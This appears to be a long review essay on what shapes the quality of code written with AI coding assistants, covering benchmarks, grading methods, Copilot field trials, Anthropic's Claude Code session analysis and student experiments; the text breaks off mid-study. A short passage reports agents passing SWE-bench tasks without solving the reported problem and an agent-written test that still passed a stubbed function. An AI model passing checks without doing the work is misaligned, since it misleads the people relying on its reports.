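# How user skill, task design, planning and checking affect the quality of code written with AI assistants

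## The tools, the measures of quality and the kinds of study

An AI coding assistant is any tool that uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code, to write or change software for a user. The earliest ones only finished the line or function that a programmer was typing. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) dates the first of these, Deep TabNine, to 2019 and GitHub Copilot to 2021. Chatbot assistants followed with ChatGPT in November 2022. The first coding agents, which write files and revise their own attempts, appeared in 2023, but the models they used were too weak for them to work well. Agents have since become ordinary working tools.

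People who use the same assistant get software of very different quality, and researchers disagree about why. Some emphasize what the user knows, which can be programming skill (knowledge of programming and computer science) or domain expertise (command of the problem the software has to solve). An accountant who has never written a program, for example, may have the domain expertise to know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. Other researchers put more weight on the kind of task, or on planning beforehand, which often produces a specification, a written statement of what the software must do. Still others emphasize checking, which is anything a user does to find faults in generated code, such as running it, reading it, testing it or asking someone to review it.

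### Three kinds of tool

Code completion suggests the next lines while the user types. The user has usually decided what the program should do and how, sees each suggestion before it enters the file, and then has to run and test the result. A chatbot takes a description in words and returns code or an explanation, which the user copies into her own files. If she asks only for a result, the model also determines the method, but she still has to test the code.

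A coding agent takes an instruction, then reads files, edits code and runs commands by itself over many steps. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) stress that agents can run the code they have written and revise it based on the result, so the tool also does some of the checking. However, GitHub states that Copilot's agents typically need human approval for sensitive actions, such as running commands on a developer's machine or merging a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can review before it becomes part of a project.

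Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines, among other things, how users and agents share decisions. It analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The agent took around ten actions per prompt. The percentages are estimates, because a language model read the transcripts and attributed the decisions.

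With that much work between prompts, a user can accept a lot of code unread. In the extreme case, called vibe coding, the user builds software by prompting and trying out the result, without reading the code. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes the developer's new role as that of a reviewer rather than a driver. It also points out that the categories are converging, since Copilot, once a completion tool, now has an agent mode. Studies of Copilot done a few years apart may therefore cover quite different tools.

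### How researchers measure quality

Output quality includes the software's correctness (whether it does what the user asked), security, and maintainability (how easily someone can understand and change the code later). A program can do well on one of these and badly on another, and each way of measuring them misses some problems.

Tests are the usual measure of correctness. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it covers only the cases that its author thought of. Many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, depend on tests. SWE-bench, one of the most widely used, takes real problem reports from open-source projects and runs tests on each proposed fix. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a task in which a wrong fix to a function called PolyFit passed because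 the test covered only inputs where both x and y had missing values. It also cites a finding that agents could pass 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had screened for quality, without solving the reported problem.

A test can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with 731 public tasks. Some tests required details missing from the instructions and so failed valid solutions, while others barely covered the requested feature. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

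Maintainers, who decide what enters a project, may also reject code that passes every test. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written pull requests for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers. Some rejections concerned style, while others concerned faults in the core function, or damage to other code, that the tests had not caught. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to a reviewer, so the gap is better evidence about tests than about what a user and an agent can achieve together.

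Human graders notice more, but they are not consistent. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without saying who wrote them, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. They rated around 85% of such changes as at least four fifths of the way to acceptance, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about final details. In OpenAI's audit, experienced engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while a review pipeline built on AI agents flagged 200.

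A rubric is meant to make such judgement more consistent. It lists the features that good work should have, and a person or a language model awards marks for each. Graded marking can catch weak work that a pass-or-fail script lets through. In one case from *SWE-Cycle* (2026), an agent's test for the handling of unusual file names covered one mode of the program but left out another that the human reference solution included. The script gave the test full marks, while the benchmark's graded judge gave it 0.25. In a starker example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), an agent's test still passed after the researchers had replaced the whole function with a line that only returned zero. The rubric for that task also identified missing edge cases, which are unusual inputs at the limits of what the program should handle. Still, a rubric misses whatever its author left out, and a marker who works from one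 reference solution may undervalue a good solution of a different kind.

Security needs a separate review because an insecure program often works well in normal use. Expert reading is slow, so many researchers rely on static analysis, software that searches code for likely faults without running it. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, compared the two methods on 1,080 AI-written samples. Human reviewers classed 61% of the samples as secure and a tool called Semgrep classed 60% as secure, but the two agreed on only 65% of individual samples. A second tool, CodeQL, agreed with the reviewers on 61% and caught about a third of the samples they had found vulnerable. The human review was also narrow, because the reviewers checked each sample only for the one type of weakness listed with it. That probably helps explain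 why two of them, working independently, agreed almost completely.

Other evidence is more favourable to the tools. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared 40 of CodeQL's verdicts with manual review and found three disagreements, one false alarm and two missed faults. It used search rules that others had already inspected and corrected for that benchmark. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (Gama, 2026) cites earlier work in which software that accumulated static-analysis warnings tended to have more real problems when it ran.

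Warnings are therefore more useful for comparing large collections of code than for judging a single program, and even then the result can depend on the choice of tool. In *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), AI-written C++ programs set off run-time safety checks 3.6 times as often as human-written ones (9.3% against 2.6% of the programs that compiled). Formal verification, which uses mathematical reasoning to look for possible violations, gave similar figures for the two groups (57% for AI and 60% for humans). The static analyser clang-tidy instead flagged the human code about twice as often.

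One way to measure maintainability is to track how soon someone changes code after it joins a project. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) counts edits and reversals within 7, 30 and 90 days, and measures the time to the first change. These measures are ambiguous because an edit may repair a fault or extend a feature that people like, and bad code may stay unchanged because developers are afraid to touch it.

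The results can also change with the method of analysis. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines in 215 projects and varied nine choices that researchers must make in any such study, such as whether to count lines or whole pull requests. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that developers changed code by Devin, an agent that works largely alone, sooner than human code. When they allowed for the fact that lines in the same project tend to change together, only 3 analyses showed this, no more than would be expected by chance. Code from agents under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to go unchanged for longer than human code, and the nine choices affected the size of this difference but rarely its direction.

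### What each kind of study can show

A randomised trial assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance. It can show that a tool caused a difference in outcome for those people, on those tasks, with that version of the tool. Some trials compare each person with herself. Chen and colleagues had every participant use both Copilot and an agent, in random order and on the same type of task, so that differences in ability between two groups could not distort the comparison. Trials have to be short, and short tasks risk a ceiling effect, in which the work is so easy that nearly everyone scores high and differences in skill don't show. Researchers also cannot randomly assign experience, so even in a randomised trial, the skilled and unskilled users being compared may differ in other ways.

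A controlled experiment also needs to change one thing at a time. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, examined 325 experiments with coding agents. In 115 of them, at least one comparison changed both the language model and the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its steps, so nobody could tell which had made the difference. The papers gave exact harness versions for only 15 experiments. They reported for only 27 whether a person, another model or no one answered the agent's requests during the work. Much of the experimental literature on agents therefore provides little evidence about how users affect the results.

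Before-and-after comparisons study the same project before and after its developers adopted AI. They can show that something changed around that time, but the cause may be something other than AI, such as the project's age or a change in staff. Adding a matched group of projects without AI helps to rule out these other causes. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) used a before-and-after comparison to study churn, the amount of code that developers rewrite, after an industry report claimed that AI was increasing it. Measured in lines, churn rose clearly in 15 projects and fell clearly in 49, so the study found no general increase.

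An observational study records what people chose to do. It can show that two things go together in real work, on a larger scale than any trial, but other differences between the people may explain the link. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its own data, because experts may choose different tasks. It made what it calls a partial correction by comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad group of occupations. This correction can't account for differences that don't appear in the transcripts.

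Reviews that combine these study designs tend to find conflicting results. In *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering*, Alenezi (2026) reviewed 48 publications, including trials, surveys, benchmarks and interview studies, and found that their results conflicted even on whether AI raises or lowers productivity.

### Who gains most, and who ends with the best code

Some of the dispute about skill comes from running two questions together. One is who improves most when given an assistant. The other is who produces the best code with it. A regression, a formula that researchers fit to data, keeps them apart:

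outcome = b0 + b1·AI + b2·skill + b3·(AI × skill)

Here AI is 1 for someone who uses the assistant and 0 for someone who does not, and the terms mean the following.

- b0 is the expected outcome for a person with a skill score of zero and no AI.
- b1 is what AI adds for that same person.
- b2 is what each extra point of skill adds when people work without AI.
- b3 is how much the benefit of AI changes with each extra point of skill. A negative b3 means that weaker users gain more.

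The gain from AI is therefore b1 + b3·skill, and among people who use AI, each extra point of skill adds b2 + b3.

In an invented example, two programmers score 40 and 80 without AI, and 75 and 85 with it. The weaker one gains 35 points and the stronger one 5, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 10. If their scores without AI serve as the measure of skill, the formula gives b0 = 0, b1 = 65, b2 = 1 and b3 = −0.75. The b1 value is the gain for a hypothetical person with no skill, so it means little by itself. The answer to the second question depends on b2 + b3, which is 0.25. Each extra point of skill still adds a quarter of a point to the result with AI, and the stronger programmer still writes the better code. The two would score the same with AI only if b3 were −1. If 85 were the top mark, however, the stronger programmer might have gained only 5 points because the test allowed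 no more.

Real data can follow this pattern. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), a study of general problem-solving rather than programming, found that the weakest users gained the most and that the skill gap narrowed by roughly 59%. Individual ability still contributed substantially to the joint result, as did a separate ability to work with AI. The formula's single skill term would miss this second ability if it measured only how well people do alone.

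### A review of the influences on quality

*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) covers 24 studies published between 2022 and 2025, many of them on Copilot or ChatGPT. It sorts the influences on quality into five groups. The table shows the number of studies in each group and how many examined that group's link with three of the quality outcomes.

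| Influence | Studies | Correctness | Security | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 14 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Task | 11 (10 in the review's text) | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| AI model | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Programming language | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Interaction between user and AI | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The evidence is uneven, with eighteen studies measuring correctness and only four measuring efficiency. Studies of maintainability mostly inferred it from static analysis, without observing anyone maintain the code. Good results came mainly from small, well-defined tasks, and correctness fell as problems became harder. The studies differed so much in tasks, data and measures that Garousi and colleagues could not pool their results into an overall estimate, so the counts show which influences researchers have studied most, not which are strongest. Garousi and colleagues also name developer expertise as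 a key influence, yet none of their five groups includes it. The closest group, interaction, covers what users do with an assistant, such as prompting in several rounds, but not their knowledge.

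## Two views of skill: AI levels programmers, or it rewards those who know more

Researchers disagree about who gains most from AI coding assistants. On the levelling view, assistants supply knowledge that weaker programmers lack, so those programmers gain the most and the skill gap shrinks. Others argue that assistants are more useful to people who already know a lot, because these people ask for the right things and notice when the answer is wrong. The levelling view is supported by better experiments, and the opposing view by larger and more recent datasets. Most of the evidence for either view measures how much people produce or whether they got what they asked for, and very little measures the quality of the code.

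### The case for levelling

Suppose two programmers have to read dates out of a text file. One has done it many times and types the code from memory, so a suggestion from the assistant saves her a few seconds. The other would have to search the web, read an explanation and adapt an example, so the same suggestion saves him perhaps 15 minutes and possibly a mistake. A tool that provides common knowledge is most useful to people who have the least of it. In the regression formula, this means b3 is negative.

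The early evidence on programming came from the laboratory. Peng and colleagues (2023) gave programmers a single task, and those with GitHub Copilot finished it in less than half the time of those without it. The experiment was important at the time, but ordinary work is more varied, and programmers spend much of their time on things other than writing code.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three randomised trials that companies had run on their own staff to test Copilot, which was then a code completion tool. Microsoft's trial began in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, and Accenture's began in July 2023 with 320. The third company, an unnamed electronics manufacturer, gave Copilot to 3,054 developers in random order over several weeks in autumn 2023. After exclusions, the analysis covered 4,867 people.

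Many developers who could have used Copilot did not. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the group with access signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails the following February raised the figure to 42.5%. Simply comparing the groups would therefore understate the tool's effect on those who used it. To correct for this, Cui and colleagues used the random offer of access as an instrument, dividing the difference in output between the groups by the difference in use. For example, if an offer raised output by 5% and use by 25 percentage points, the estimated effect on users would be 20%. They also gave more weight to the weeks when use differed most between the groups.

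On this calculation, developers who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests per week. The standard error was 10.3%, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the third company, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture abandoned another trial after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was negative and very imprecise, and including it lowers the combined figure to 21%.

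Only Microsoft supplied hire dates and job levels, so the evidence on skill comes from that company alone. Cui and colleagues split its developers at the median in three ways.

| Group at Microsoft | Increase in pull requests with Copilot |
|---|---|
| Shorter time at the company | 39% |
| Longer time at the company | 13% |
| Junior level | 40% |
| Senior level | 7% |
| Lower output before the trial | 33% |
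| Higher output before the trial | 24% |

The same pattern held for commits (saved sets of changes) and builds (attempts to turn the code into a running program). In all nine comparisons, the group with less experience or lower output gained more. Studies of customer-support staff (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) and professional writing (Noy and Zhang, 2023) also found that the least skilled workers gained most from AI. Supporters of levelling can also cite a randomised trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI on projects they knew well.

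However, none of the nine differences was statistically significant. The gap in pull requests between junior and senior staff came closest, but chance alone would produce one that large about one time in eight. The nine comparisons are also not independent evidence, since they all concern the same people. When Cui and colleagues compared everyone who had been offered Copilot with everyone who had not, the gaps became significant, with pull requests up 15% among newer employees and down 5% among longer-serving ones. But newer employees were also more likely to adopt the tool and keep using it, so those gaps reflect both how many people used Copilot and how much it helped them.

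Time at Microsoft is also a rough measure of skill. The median tenure was between two and four years, so an engineer with one year at Microsoft and fifteen elsewhere falls in the less experienced half. Job level is probably a better measure of programming skill, and the gap in pull requests is larger when engineers are grouped by level than by tenure.

### What a count of completed tasks leaves out

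A count of pull requests does not distinguish a one-line fix from a new feature, or sound work from poor work. Cui and colleagues had no access to the code itself, but Microsoft's records included some indirect signs of quality. The share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%. The number of comments, the number of clashes with other people's changes and the time to completion did not clearly change.

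Results were less favourable at Accenture, where the number of builds rose by 92% but the share that succeeded fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues say this may be because developers were accepting suggestions and then compiling the program to see whether they worked. A failed build does little harm if the developer repairs it at once, so the lower success rate doesn't prove that the finished code was worse. The researchers tentatively concluded that the effect on quality may differ from company to company.

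The trials that best support levelling in output split only one quality measure by experience, the build success rate at Microsoft, and it hardly changed for either newer or longer-serving staff. They therefore provide almost no evidence of levelling in quality. Review complicates the comparison further, because a more senior developer often reads a pull request before it enters the project. A junior developer's accepted work then reflects the senior's judgement as well as the assistant's knowledge, and someone working alone would not have that help.

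More code also doesn't produce an equal increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools. By the time developers had moved on to autonomous agents, their commits had risen by a cumulative 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. If weaker programmers gain more commits, some of that extra code may never reach users.

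### The case that knowledge pays

One argument is that the better coding agents become at writing code, the more the result depends on the user's judgement. She no longer needs to write the code, but she still has to decide what to ask for and whether the result is right. Because the agent can produce a command in a second, knowing its exact form becomes less valuable. It becomes more valuable to understand the problem, for example to know that a bookkeeping script must treat a refund differently from a cancelled sale, because the agent will act on whatever it was told and may fill any gap with a plausible guess. A user who doesn't understand the problem can't name the unusual cases in advance or easily tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

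The largest body of evidence for this view is Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and rate the user on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating was based on how precisely the user framed her directions, what she asked the agent to verify, and whether she tended to correct the agent or the other way around. It applies to the task rather than the person, so a senior engineer asking her first question about Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant with no programming background can count as an expert if he states the rules exactly and catches the case that the script gets wrong at the end of the month.

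The model also rated whether the user in each session had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed at what she set out to do, and then scored the evidence for that rating. A session counted as a "verified success" if it was rated successful and had at least one hard sign of success, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

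| Outcome | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

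Trouble here means clear evidence in the transcript that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. An abandoned session is one that failed without producing a line of code. Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, with little after that. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of the subject brings most of the benefit and deep specialization adds only a little more.

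Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical prompt in an expert session set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words in a novice session. Part of that gap reflects differences in the work, but after Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale was still associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. This fits the idea that experts can hand over larger pieces of work at a time, though more output isn't necessarily better output.

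The success rates in the table come from comparisons between similar sessions, which partly correct for experts' choice of tasks. Anthropic estimated a task's value from freelance job postings, and that value is only a rough guide to difficulty. The occupational control only separated software workers from everyone else. Anthropic also lists model family as a control for output but not for success, so if experts tended to choose stronger models, some of their advantage may come from the model.

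Experts' and novices' rates of recovery from trouble are especially hard to compare, because experts ran into trouble less often and their troubled sessions had about twice the average estimated value of novices'. Anthropic suggests that this difference may explain part of the gap in recovery, since novices get stuck on routine problems and experts on hard ones. But harder problems should lower the experts' recovery rate, so the gap may understate what expertise contributes, unless the novices who get stuck on routine work are an unusually weak group.

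### Two ratings from one transcript

A more serious problem is that Anthropic rated both expertise and success from the same text. Suppose one user tells the agent to run all the tests before it finishes. Her request raises her expertise rating, which is based partly on what users ask the agent to verify. It also makes the transcript more likely to end with passing tests, which are a hard sign of success. Another user might get an equally good script, try it out on his own machine and close the window. His session contains no hard sign of success, so it can't count as a verified success. Rated expertise and verified success would therefore be linked to some extent even if both users had ended up with the same software.

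The outcome can also affect the expertise rating. When an agent handles a task well, the user has little reason to hesitate or repeat herself, so her directions look precise. If it handles the task badly, the exchange fills with confusion, and the rating model may attribute some of that to the user. People make the same mistake when they judge a manager's competence after hearing how well the company did that year. The rating model read the whole transcript, so it could have made this mistake too.

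These problems probably don't account for the whole result. A session can count as a partial success without hard evidence, yet novices still trail by at least 14 percentage points on that measure. Abandonment depends partly on whether the session produced any code, which is easier to establish than whether the user knew the subject. Still, each of these figures depends on a model's reading of the transcript.

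Anthropic tested its classifiers, the prompts that make the model sort sessions into categories. Their results agreed with automatic records in the expected ways and matched those of a stronger reference model on most sessions. This is some evidence against careless reading, but weaker evidence against bias, since both models may associate the same writing style with expertise. Human labels would help, but Anthropic considers the sessions potentially too long and complex for people to label reliably. A cleaner study would measure expertise before the session, perhaps with a short test on the subject, and have someone who had not seen the transcript run and review the code afterwards.

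### Programming skill and domain expertise

In professional software work, programming skill and domain expertise usually come together. If someone has written payroll software for ten years, she knows both programming and payroll, so we can't tell which kind of knowledge explains her success. Anthropic's data help separate the two because they include people who know a field well but don't write software for a living.

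The model could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions. It used clues such as file names, the vocabulary of the prompts and the documents involved, and was instructed not to treat coding itself as evidence of a coding job. A lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts therefore counts as a lawyer.

In sessions that added or changed code, software workers reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software workers, and managers slightly outperformed them on verified success. Software workers and everyone else both improved over the seven months, and the five-point gap between them did not change.

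Both views can draw support from these figures. Those who think AI levels programmers can argue that people without a software background now succeed at programming almost as often as professionals, which would have been hard to imagine with completion tools. Those who think it rewards knowledge can reply that users who understand the task still achieve verified success about twice as often as those who don't, so the assistant has only changed which knowledge matters. Anthropic takes roughly the second view, holding that the ability to steer the agent comes more from knowing the domain than from being able to write code.

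Anthropic studied only people who were using an agent, so its figures are evidence about who gets the best result with AI (b2 + b3 in the formula), not about who gains most. As a hypothetical example, if software workers had succeeded in 20% of their coding tasks without an agent and other people in 2%, the agent would have added 14 points for the software workers and 27 for everyone else. The gap would have fallen from 18 points to 5, with the software workers still ahead.

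The comparison between occupations also has weaknesses. Success means people got what they set out to get, and a lawyer's script may be a much smaller task than an engineer's change to a banking system. Lawyers who choose to use a coding agent are also unlikely to be typical lawyers, and some may program quite well. Managers may score high partly because they are more likely to say explicitly that they got what they wanted, which counts as a hard sign of success.

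The expertise rating doesn't separate domain knowledge from programming knowledge either. Anthropic calls it domain expertise, but in a session about repairing software, the domain is software. Anthropic's example of an expert request shows deep knowledge of the codebase and the technical environment, which most people would call programming skill. More than half of all sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code or coordinating other agents. The steep rise from novice to intermediate may therefore reflect a good deal of programming knowledge. The claim that a coding background matters little thus depends mainly on the comparison between occupations.

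### Experience in Cursor and on GitHub

Other researchers have measured experience more simply, without reading transcripts. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied Cursor, a programming environment that added an agent in November 2024. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, his data covered 86,665 developers in 1,000 organisations. Developers with one standard deviation more work experience (6.6 years) accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate, and the difference remained after he allowed for role, seniority and sector. With autocompletion, less experienced workers were more likely to accept suggestions.

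Sarkar also analysed the messages developers sent to the agent. LeadDev reports that nearly two thirds of the opening messages asked it to write code. With each additional standard deviation of experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask for a plan first and 0.8 points less likely to ask the agent to explain code. People who planned first also accepted more of the agent's code. These results are compatible with the idea that experienced developers describe their tasks better and so get code closer to what they had in mind.

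Acceptance is an uncertain sign of quality, however, because a developer may accept code either because it is good or because she can't see what is wrong with it. Designers in Sarkar's data accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, but this is weak evidence that they got better code, since they may have asked for simpler things or noticed fewer faults. The same doubt applies to the Microsoft trial, where developers with lower earlier output accepted 25.9% of Copilot's suggestions and their more productive colleagues accepted 24.2%. Supporters of the knowledge view who treat high acceptance as a sign of good judgement among experienced agent users need to explain why it isn't also one among weaker users of completion.

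Sarkar did have a better indicator of quality for whole organisations, the rate at which developers later reversed changes. He compared 24 organisations that already used Cursor with 8 that did not, before and after the agent became the default. Merged changes rose by 39%, and the reversal rate did not change significantly over six months. That makes a sharp fall in quality less likely, but it doesn't show whether experienced or inexperienced developers wrote better code.

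Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) studied the same question on GitHub in *Who is using AI to code?*, and their message changed between versions. They trained a classifier to recognize Python functions that a language model had probably written, then tracked how each developer's output changed as she used more AI. The first version, from June 2025, reported the effect on output only for developers as a whole. It found that newer GitHub users relied more on AI and suggested that, other things being equal, this would narrow the productivity gap between junior and senior developers.

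The version in *Science*, Daniotti et al. (2026), estimated the effect separately by seniority, using data on 100,097 American developers. Early-career developers used AI more, and the newest GitHub users had it write 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced. But the researchers found no statistically significant effect on early-career developers' output. Among senior developers, using AI to write 29% of functions, the average American share at the end of 2024, raised commits by an estimated 6.2%. "Beginners hardly benefit at all," Daniotti says in *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, an account from the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study.

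That is somewhat stronger than the result supports. A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another don't by themselves show that the groups differ, because the second estimate may be less precise. Comparing each developer with herself removes stable differences such as talent, but a developer may use AI more in the months when she also has more work to do. Daniotti and his coauthors also show that the classifier's mistakes shrink the estimated effects, and if it were less accurate on beginners' code, the estimate for beginners would shrink more. The researchers think that senior developers may gain because they understand AI-written code faster and spot its mistakes. They can't test this with their data, because they count commits and leave quality for later research.

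*Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) examined open-source projects run by American public companies around the launch of Copilot. Senior developers became more productive at coding, while juniors created more valuable projects. Ye's explanation is that AI made routine coding a weaker sign of talent, so juniors with careers to build turned to more creative work. If that is right, a study that only counted code would show juniors gaining little from AI, even though their projects had become more valuable.

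### Why the findings differ

These studies use the same words, experience and benefit, for different things.

| Study | What counted as skill | What counted as a good result | Did the skill comparison include work without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Time at Microsoft, job level or earlier output | Pull requests completed | Yes, with random access to the tool |
| Daniotti et al. | Career stage of GitHub developers | Commits | Yes, the same developer over time |
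| Sarkar | Years of work | Agent code accepted | No |
| Anthropic | Apparent command of the task | User's goal reached | No |

The last column shows that some of these findings are compatible. Sarkar and Anthropic found that people who know more do better with an agent, which can be true even if people who know less gain more from having an assistant at all. Cui et al. and Daniotti et al. do disagree, because both estimated how much AI adds for each group and found opposite patterns.

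The change in tools may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it. Completion fills in details that a beginner doesn't know, while an agent leaves the user with the parts of the work that favour experience. Sarkar's results support this explanation well, since within a single product, acceptance rose with experience for the agent and fell with it for autocompletion. But senior developers also benefited more in the GitHub data, which end in 2024, when most developers were still using completion and chatbots.

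The setting may matter as much. A junior developer at Microsoft has passed a hiring process, works on defined tasks and has colleagues to review the result. A newcomer on GitHub may be a student or a hobbyist with none of that support. An assistant could help the Microsoft junior a great deal by filling small gaps in her knowledge, but help the hobbyist much less because he can't tell which suggestions to trust. This would also fit Anthropic's results, in which the largest step is from novice to intermediate. No study has tested this explanation directly, and the Microsoft pattern is weak enough that chance may explain some of the disagreement.

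The evidence best supports the modest claim that people who understand the task tend to get more of what they want from an agent, even if they aren't software professionals. It doesn't show whether they also get more correct, secure or maintainable code, because none of these studies had anyone run or read the finished programs and compare them by the user's skill. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Maryland have studied skill in controlled experiments.

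## Does the user's skill still matter when an agent writes the code?

Two studies appear to disagree on whether the user's skill still matters. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) found that students who knew more computer science built better applications with an agent, although none of them could see the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found that students' knowledge of web programming made no detectable difference to the accuracy of a game they built with an agent.

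The results are probably compatible. Balepur's students could paste a full list of requirements into the agent, and all the agent users scored highly. Thorgeirsson's students had to describe the application themselves, and none got full marks. If that difference explains the results, skill now matters less for producing code than for stating what the code should do. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

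### Building applications without seeing the code

Thorgeirsson and colleagues at ETH Zurich recruited 100 students from local universities. All had completed an introductory computing course, had used language models for programming and had a good command of English. About half were studying engineering or technology. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which left them less freedom to pick favourable results afterwards.

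Each student took a 12-question test of computer science. The questions used pseudocode, a generic notation that resembles many programming languages, and covered definitions, following what code does and completing unfinished code. For the writing test, students had 20 minutes to explain a technical concept from their studies to an educated non-expert. A third test measured general reasoning with puzzles such as letter series and rotated shapes.

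According to heise's *What makes good vibe coders?*, the students had to rebuild a meal planner, add features to an app for organising university courses, and rebuild an abstract app with no discernible purpose. They tried out a working sample rather than reading a written specification, then described what they wanted to an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The platform showed them the resulting application but blurred the code. It also told them how many of the sample's features they had tried, because some people in a pilot study had overlooked features. In all but 3 of the 300 submissions, the student had tried every feature, so the scores depend mainly on how well students could get the agent to reproduce what they had seen.

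One of the researchers graded the applications feature by feature, without knowing who had built each one. This avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, in which a model judged expertise and success from the same transcript. The average score was 45 out of 100 and the highest was 83.

| Student's test | Correlation with application score | Correlation after controlling for general reasoning |
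|---|---|---|
| Computer science | .39 | .28 |
| Writing | .29 | .19 (not significant) |
| General reasoning | .35 | – |

A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. With a correlation of .39, a student who outscored about 84% of the group on the computer science test would be expected to score about 7 points above average on the applications. Computer science and writing together accounted for 21% of the variation in application scores, and the separate contribution of computer science was about twice that of writing. The other 79% came from other factors, including measurement error.

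Students who reason well may do well on every test, so the last column of the table adjusts for reasoning ability. Computer science still predicted the score after this adjustment, but the evidence for writing became inconclusive. The adjustment is imperfect because the reasoning test was not very consistent internally, and a noisy measure of general ability removes only part of that ability's influence. The essay marks were also noisy. The two graders agreed slightly less than the preregistered target, which may have made writing look less important than it is.

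The results did not support Thorgeirsson and colleagues' expectation that writing would matter most for the abstract app. The correlation with writing was .24 for the abstract app, .25 for the added features and .15 for the rebuilt app with an obvious purpose. They had expected a larger difference because a model can infer much of what a user wants from the name "meal planner", but cannot do this for an app without a purpose.

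Nobody could see the code, so the better computer science students can't have gained their advantage by reading or repairing it. The researchers suggest that these students may be better at breaking a problem into parts, or may know more of the vocabulary for describing programs. Their advantage extended beyond the layout of buttons to the meal planner's calculations, such as adding up calories and comparing costs with a budget, where the correlation was .32.

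Practice with AI is a less likely explanation. Students who said they used language models more often scored lower on the applications (a correlation of −.26) and wrote weaker essays (−.28), while their computer science results were no better or worse. This finding is exploratory and doesn't show that using AI makes people worse at vibe coding. Heavy use may weaken people's writing, or people who find writing hard may use AI more often.

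### An agent that evened out the scores

Balepur and colleagues gave 54 computer science students from two American colleges up to 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. The web page also had to be centred and show whose turn it was or how the game had ended.

The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two assistants, both based on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files. The other was a chatbot that could not see the files and gave only short, generic snippets, so students had to write most of the code themselves. An ordinary chatbot would have written the whole game on request, so the study is closer to comparing an agent with traditional programming with a good reference book.

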